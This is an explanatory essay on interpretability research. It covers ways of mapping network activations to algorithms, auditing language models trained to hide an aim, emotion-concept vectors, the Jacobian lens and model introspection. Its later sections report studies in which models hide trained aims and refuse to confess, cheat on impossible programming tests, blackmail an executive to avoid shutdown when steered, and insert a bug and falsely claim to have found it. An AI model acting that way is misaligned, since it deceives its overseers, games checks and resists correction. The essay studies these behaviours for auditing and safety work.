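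Unlike Putnam's argument, the new theorem requires that the network already solve the task, so a rock does not count as computing XOR, and neither does a network trained to compute AND. But the test cannot rule out any algorithm that gives the right answers and fits in the network. An inspector who accepts any mapping can therefore learn hardly more about the algorithm from the test than from the network's inputs and outputs. The theorem covers only interventions that copy values from other runs, so she might learn more by overwriting activations with arbitrary numbers, but she would first have to know what those numbers should mean in the algorithm.

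### Allowing only simple mappings

Since the trouble comes from complicated mappings, researchers could accept only linear mappings, or only the simplest ones. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the fit with linear mappings improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most powerful mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start. They were inclined to trust the linear result but admitted that they could not formally justify this. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that they too can supply some of the answer.

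This reply works only if networks store information in a simple form. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that some do not, such as evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix. The correct mapping can be very complicated in ordinary computers too. If a server's memory is encrypted, for example, an inspector who accepted only simple mappings would conclude that the server was running no programs.

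Simple mappings do not guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations whose mappings all used thresholds on neurons. They report that simplicity never singled out one explanation in their experiments, so choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. They also doubt that anyone should reject a quite different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

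### Testing mappings on new inputs

The mapping in the theorem amounts to an infinite table of inputs and answers. Nobody could learn it from a limited number of examples, so a mapping that works on inputs it was not trained on should be more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues found that one kind of mapping did well on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in training, but its accuracy was low when the names were new too.

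The result depends on how different the new inputs are, and the inspector has to decide which differences matter. She assumes that a mapping that reflects the network's real workings will carry over to the new inputs and that a fabricated one will not. This assumption is reasonable for language, where there is always another sentence to try. It doesn't help with XOR, because the inspector has already used all four possible inputs.

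### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether it matters that there are so many explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or change a network's answers could use any explanation that allows her to do so.

This assumes that she will use the explanation only in circumstances like the ones she tested. The match and mismatch explanations make the same predictions until somebody overwrites R, and then at least one of them is wrong. An engineer who planned to correct the circuit by changing R would need to know which.

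Whether we can identify a control state depends on whether the remaining explanations agree about it. In all of them, a low P means two 1s, but they differ on whether any neuron in the circuit registers that the inputs match.

### Networks built from known programs

Researchers can also test their methods on networks built from known programs, as Khan and colleagues did with their 84 small transformers. Researchers can make such a network by writing a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what the parts of a transformer can do, and translating it into weights.

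In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct sequence, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, with different weights and layouts but the same algorithm.

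Tests on such networks can show that a method fails, but they cannot guarantee that it will succeed on a trained network, which may well mix several algorithms or store information less tidily than a translated program does. A translated network may also match algorithms other than the one it was translated from. Researchers treat the original program as the right answer because they know how the network was made, and an inspector who has only a trained network lacks that knowledge.

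### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva used their networks to test a method for determining whether two networks run the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. This lets them compare families of networks, which makes sense if any single network fits many explanations.

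To compare networks A and B, Sun and Toneva alter parts of A that do not affect how it does the task, making a variant that should still run A's algorithm. They then test whether A's activations are closer to the variant's or to B's, measuring closeness by how well a linear conversion turns one set into the other. B should be closer about half the time if it runs the same algorithm as A, and almost never if it runs a different one. They repeat this many times in both directions and calculate a score, which is 1 if the variant and the other network are closer equally often and 0 if the variant is always closer.

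Networks built from the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. So the method could tell individual programs apart and also detect that some were more alike than others.

Sun and Toneva then tried it on language models completing sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier researchers had concluded that GPT-2 models of different sizes use one circuit for this task and Pythia models use another. The scores were mostly consistent with that conclusion, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only suggest a possible reason.

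If these results hold up, an inspector who understands a small model could check whether her explanation also applies to a large one, much as an engineer might check whether a profile for one version of Linux suits another. She would still need a model that somebody already understands, and she would need to know which parts of each network matter for the task. Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier studies of GPT-2 and Pythia.

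The method still depends on the choice of mapping. Sun and Toneva compare activations by linear conversion, so they could miss nonlinear similarities. Their definition of equivalence also requires deciding in advance which mappings between networks and explanations are acceptable and how detailed an explanation should be. They acknowledge that if every mapping were acceptable, Sutter and colleagues' result would apply here too, and the definition would no longer distinguish one algorithm from another.

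## Language models trained to hide an aim

Méloux and colleagues listed every explanation of networks with a few neurons, but a large language model has far too many parts for that. Researchers have instead asked the narrower question of whether a given model has an aim that it doesn't disclose. To know the right answer in advance, they train a model to have such an aim, then train it not to admit this.

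### What researchers open when they open a model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it calculates a score for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually with a high score, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Someone could describe this process in terms of:

- the voltages on the chips
- the numbers that the voltages represent, including the activations
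- learned features, which are patterns in the numbers that go with something meaningful, such as the Golden Gate Bridge
- the character that the text presents, usually a polite assistant with a name.

Researchers who inspect a language model's internals read its numbers, not the hardware's voltages. The same bits could stand for different numbers, as they could in the Atari games, but engineers chose the format, so researchers can print the correct numbers with a single command. They therefore start inside a virtual machine and skip the step from hardware to software, which Sloman thought was very hard. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) states that its experiments concern the model's computation, not its physical implementation.

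Engineers decide how many layers a language model has, and how each layer reads and adds to a shared list of numbers for each token. Training then sets the weights, and nobody decides what each pattern will represent. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* observes that people can inspect every component of a language model but don't know the principles by which the components work together. Sloman was pessimistic about inferring control states, but he exempted anyone who has the system's design. A model's developers have the design of only its lower levels, so the difficulty remains at the higher levels.

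*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's novel. The same model can also write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a news article with no assistant in it. An aim that the assistant conceals may therefore show up when the model writes something else.

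### Blind audits

Companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy those biases and to hide that it was doing so. Teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three out of four teams found the aim.

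The audit showed that people can discover a hidden aim, but it involved only four teams, so it gave little information about how much each kind of evidence generally contributes. The same teams also could not repeat it once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a larger test with an automated auditor. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. One method used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, the stronger of which penalised confessions directly. Combining the behaviours and methods gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

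The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the auditor could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and see the target continue many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and see the target write many users' messages | 53.2% |
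| Chat, and see the target continue many answers with a chosen opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steer the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all rely on behaviour. They did no better than chat when the auditor had to think of its own prompts, and helped only when another model supplied a wide variety of them.

Two of them work by bypassing the model's usual behaviour as an assistant. One target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this by chatting. But when the target was made to write users' messages, it partly reproduced its training data, writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the assistant treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.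 No tool that used activations helped the auditor find this behaviour.

Those tools did help with some other models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent among those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. One such model was sceptical about regulating AI. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits activations into features), and in 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words. Two of the behavioural tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

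The auditor did slightly worse with activation tools than without them on models that had received the stronger training. The hardest targets were those that had also learned from conversations, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models.

Sometimes the auditor had the right evidence but could not use it. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and never tried the right kind of task. Jonas and Kording similarly had complete access to their microprocessor, but that access did not give them hypotheses. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools.

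The advantage of behavioural tools may also depend on which aim the model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a different auditing game, in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Planted and unplanned aims

Aims that nobody planted might be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that brief extra training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas an aim that developed over all of training might be spread more widely. But researchers train the models they test not to confess, and a model with an unplanned aim may have had no such training, which could make its aim easier to find.

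MacDiarmid and colleagues produced a model somewhere between the two. They trained it on documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then rewarded it for success at tasks from Anthropic's ordinary training. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained directly. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on programming tasks by itself, so an auditor who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

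### Reading and changing emotion concepts

An aim can last through a whole conversation, but other control states come and go. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for states related to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character feeling that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each set of stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in unemotional text, which left one vector, or list of numbers, for each emotion. The more closely the model's activations line up with the vector for desperation, the higher the reading for desperation. The labelled stories provide a reference for these readings, as healthy volunteers did for brain scans.

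The readings depend on a text's meaning as well as its wording. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller, the readings change if the dose goes from safe to dangerous, even though only a number in the message differs.

To test whether these states affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding the vectors to its activations as it ran. In one experiment the model chose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers scored each activity with the Elo system used in chess. Adding the bliss vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the hostility vector lowered it by 303. In chess, a player with a 212-point lead has an expected score of about 77 per cent.

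Steering also changed more serious choices. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. When the researchers added the desperation vector at a twentieth of the activations' usual size, the model blackmailed him in 72 per cent of runs. When they subtracted the same amount, it never did. They also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they subtracted the desperation vector and about 70 per cent when they added it.

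These are control states in the same sense as a thermostat's setting, since changing them changes what the model does. But they may not be states of the assistant. The desperation vector is also active when the model reads about a desperate user or story character, and it changes with the passage the model is working on instead of persisting like a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model learned these patterns to predict what people in texts would do. If so, steering might only make the model write the assistant as a more desperate character, who acts accordingly. They accept this, but reply that the model acts by writing that character, so whatever drives the character also drives the model's behaviour.

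A vector might also carry something broader than the emotion it is named after. Some results are evidence against the simplest version of this, in which the vectors only make the model more positive or negative. The happy and sad vectors both reduced blackmail. Strong anger also reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had no secret left to threaten to reveal.

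*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions do not have the uniform neural signatures that the vectors suggest. It adds that an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while Claude's states only adjust its output. Sloman's account of grief similarly requires a partial loss of control over attention. The steering experiments measured choices, so they could not show such a loss.

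### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues developed a method that does not require a list of states to look for. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final activations, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gives a table of numbers, *J*. Let *h* be the activations the inspector wants to read, and let *W* be the table with which the model turns its final activations into scores for tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, the readout is

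scores = *W* × *J* × *h*.

A token scores high if these activations tend to make the model produce it, now or later, whether or not the model does so this time. The method is called the Jacobian lens because a table like *J* is called a Jacobian in mathematics.

When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that represented "spider" with the part for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

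Swaps of the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, rather than that the "ant" pattern worked by containing a little of the answer "6". Sutter and colleagues' theorem raised the objection that an unrestricted mapping can itself produce the result attributed to the model. The lens is less open to this objection. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that the lens comes from the model's own response to small changes, rather than being fitted to a desired readout.

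Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to Marks and colleagues' model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens, even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. An older method, which applies *W* to the activations without *J*, found neither word in the model with the aim.

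This is good evidence that training changed the model in a way its ordinary answers did not show, but weaker evidence that the model had an aim. The model had learned to satisfy reward models, but it had also learned that they are biased, and that belief alone might make both words appear in the readout. It can be similarly hard to separate a person's beliefs from their desires by looking at their choices. The researchers also knew which words to count. And because they only read the activations in this test, it can't show that these states caused the model to put chocolate in the recipes.

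A similar doubt applies to MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, because the words in its readout may partly reflect what it had read about. When a user asked it for a program to check credit card numbers, the readout at the start of the answer included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But many such words already appeared after the model had read the documents about cheating, before it had been rewarded for cheating. Practice at programming tasks then strengthened them, and safety training weakened them.

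An intervention gave clearer results in the blackmail test. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, which suggested that it had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 such tokens, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71, and blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. So a state that favoured good behaviour had concealed a fairly small tendency to blackmail. But words like "fake" have other uses, so removing their patterns may have affected more than the recognition of a test.

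The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, some of its readouts make no sense, and it lists words without showing how they relate. It also misses a good deal of routine processing. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They warn that a well-practised bad habit might bypass the lens in the same way.

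Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models, though it had some outside scrutiny before publication. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired Anthropic's paper. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

### Asking the model about itself

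An auditor could also ask a model what state it is in. The answer is behaviour, and it is informative only if something inside the model monitors that state and affects what the model writes. Even then, the answer may be incomplete, because inner states can be too complex and fleeting to put into words, as Sloman and Chrisley pointed out.

Training can also make the answers unreliable. Sheshadri and colleagues' targets often confessed when asked, until they were trained not to. But when the auditor steered them towards honesty, they often admitted to bad aims they did not have, which helps explain why the steering tool did worse than chat alone.

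To check a model's self-reports, researchers need to compare them with a state they know is present. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by adding the vector for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the concept correctly, and reported the thought before writing the concept's name. Otherwise, the model might have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded most often when the injection was about two thirds of the way through its layers.

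Others have repeated the experiment on models whose activations anyone can inspect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) used 821 concepts and found that a Qwen and a Llama model both detected many injections. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few trials the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as 10 and 6 per cent respectively. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common wrong guess.

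*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows that Gemma3-27B's ability to detect injected concepts varied widely from concept to concept. Over 500 concepts, it detected 38.2 per cent of injections on average. It detected 55 of the concepts, including garlic and scorpions, at least nine times in ten, and never detected 63 others, including irony, karma and mirrors. Even for the concepts it detected most reliably, it named the wrong concept in about a third of its detections.

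A denial is therefore weak evidence that there was no injection. Suppose the chance of an injection is 50 per cent, and a model detects 38.2 per cent of injections with no false alarms. If the model reports nothing, the chance that there was an injection falls only to 38 per cent.

In some denials, the model may have detected the injection but failed to report it. In the Qwen and Llama models, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, but later layers reduced the effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing the patterns involved in refusing requests raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

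It remains unclear what the models detect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that the detections are accurate but asks whether a model represents its own state or reacts to something irregular, as a driver can tell from a strange noise that something is wrong with the car without knowing anything about the engine. In support of the second possibility, *Latent Introspection* cites evidence that models cannot reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. Special training can raise the detection rate to 95.5 per cent, but it may create a new ability rather than reveal an existing one.

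Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence of selectivity. They split each concept's vector into the part that the lens can read, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the rest. Injecting the readable part produced nearly as many correct reports as injecting the lens's own pattern for the word, while injecting the rest produced few. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems unavailable for report.

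Asking a model about a state can also make that state readable by the monitor. When a model continued a text with lines of about equal length, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. An inspector would be wrong to conclude from this that the count had been available in that form before the question.

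### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor much more to read than a yes or no. Models use some of this writing to reach their answers. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the words the lens found most active while Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems. This hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text. But models can also do short calculations without writing out the steps. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, though the model wrote only the answer.

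A model's written reasoning may describe its method accurately but omit what led the model to choose it. Sonnet 4.5 cheated in 30 per cent of runs on one of the impossible programming tasks, adding up a long list of numbers extremely fast. With the desperation vector added, it cheated in every run. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues give, the model explains that a formula will pass because the test lists follow a regular pattern. Nothing in the text sounds desperate, so an auditor who read it would learn how the model cheated but not that its activations had been changed.

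The activations may also show a decision before the text does. During Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a fault in some code and decided to insert one and claim to have discovered it. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. The researchers selected this single case, and they do not say how often the same words appear when a model behaves honestly.

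In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the readout, yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or an obviously mistaken claim about someone else's preferences, it argued for the statement only 3 per cent of the time. An auditor who saw only the finished answers about the model's own preferences would have taken those arguments for its reasons.
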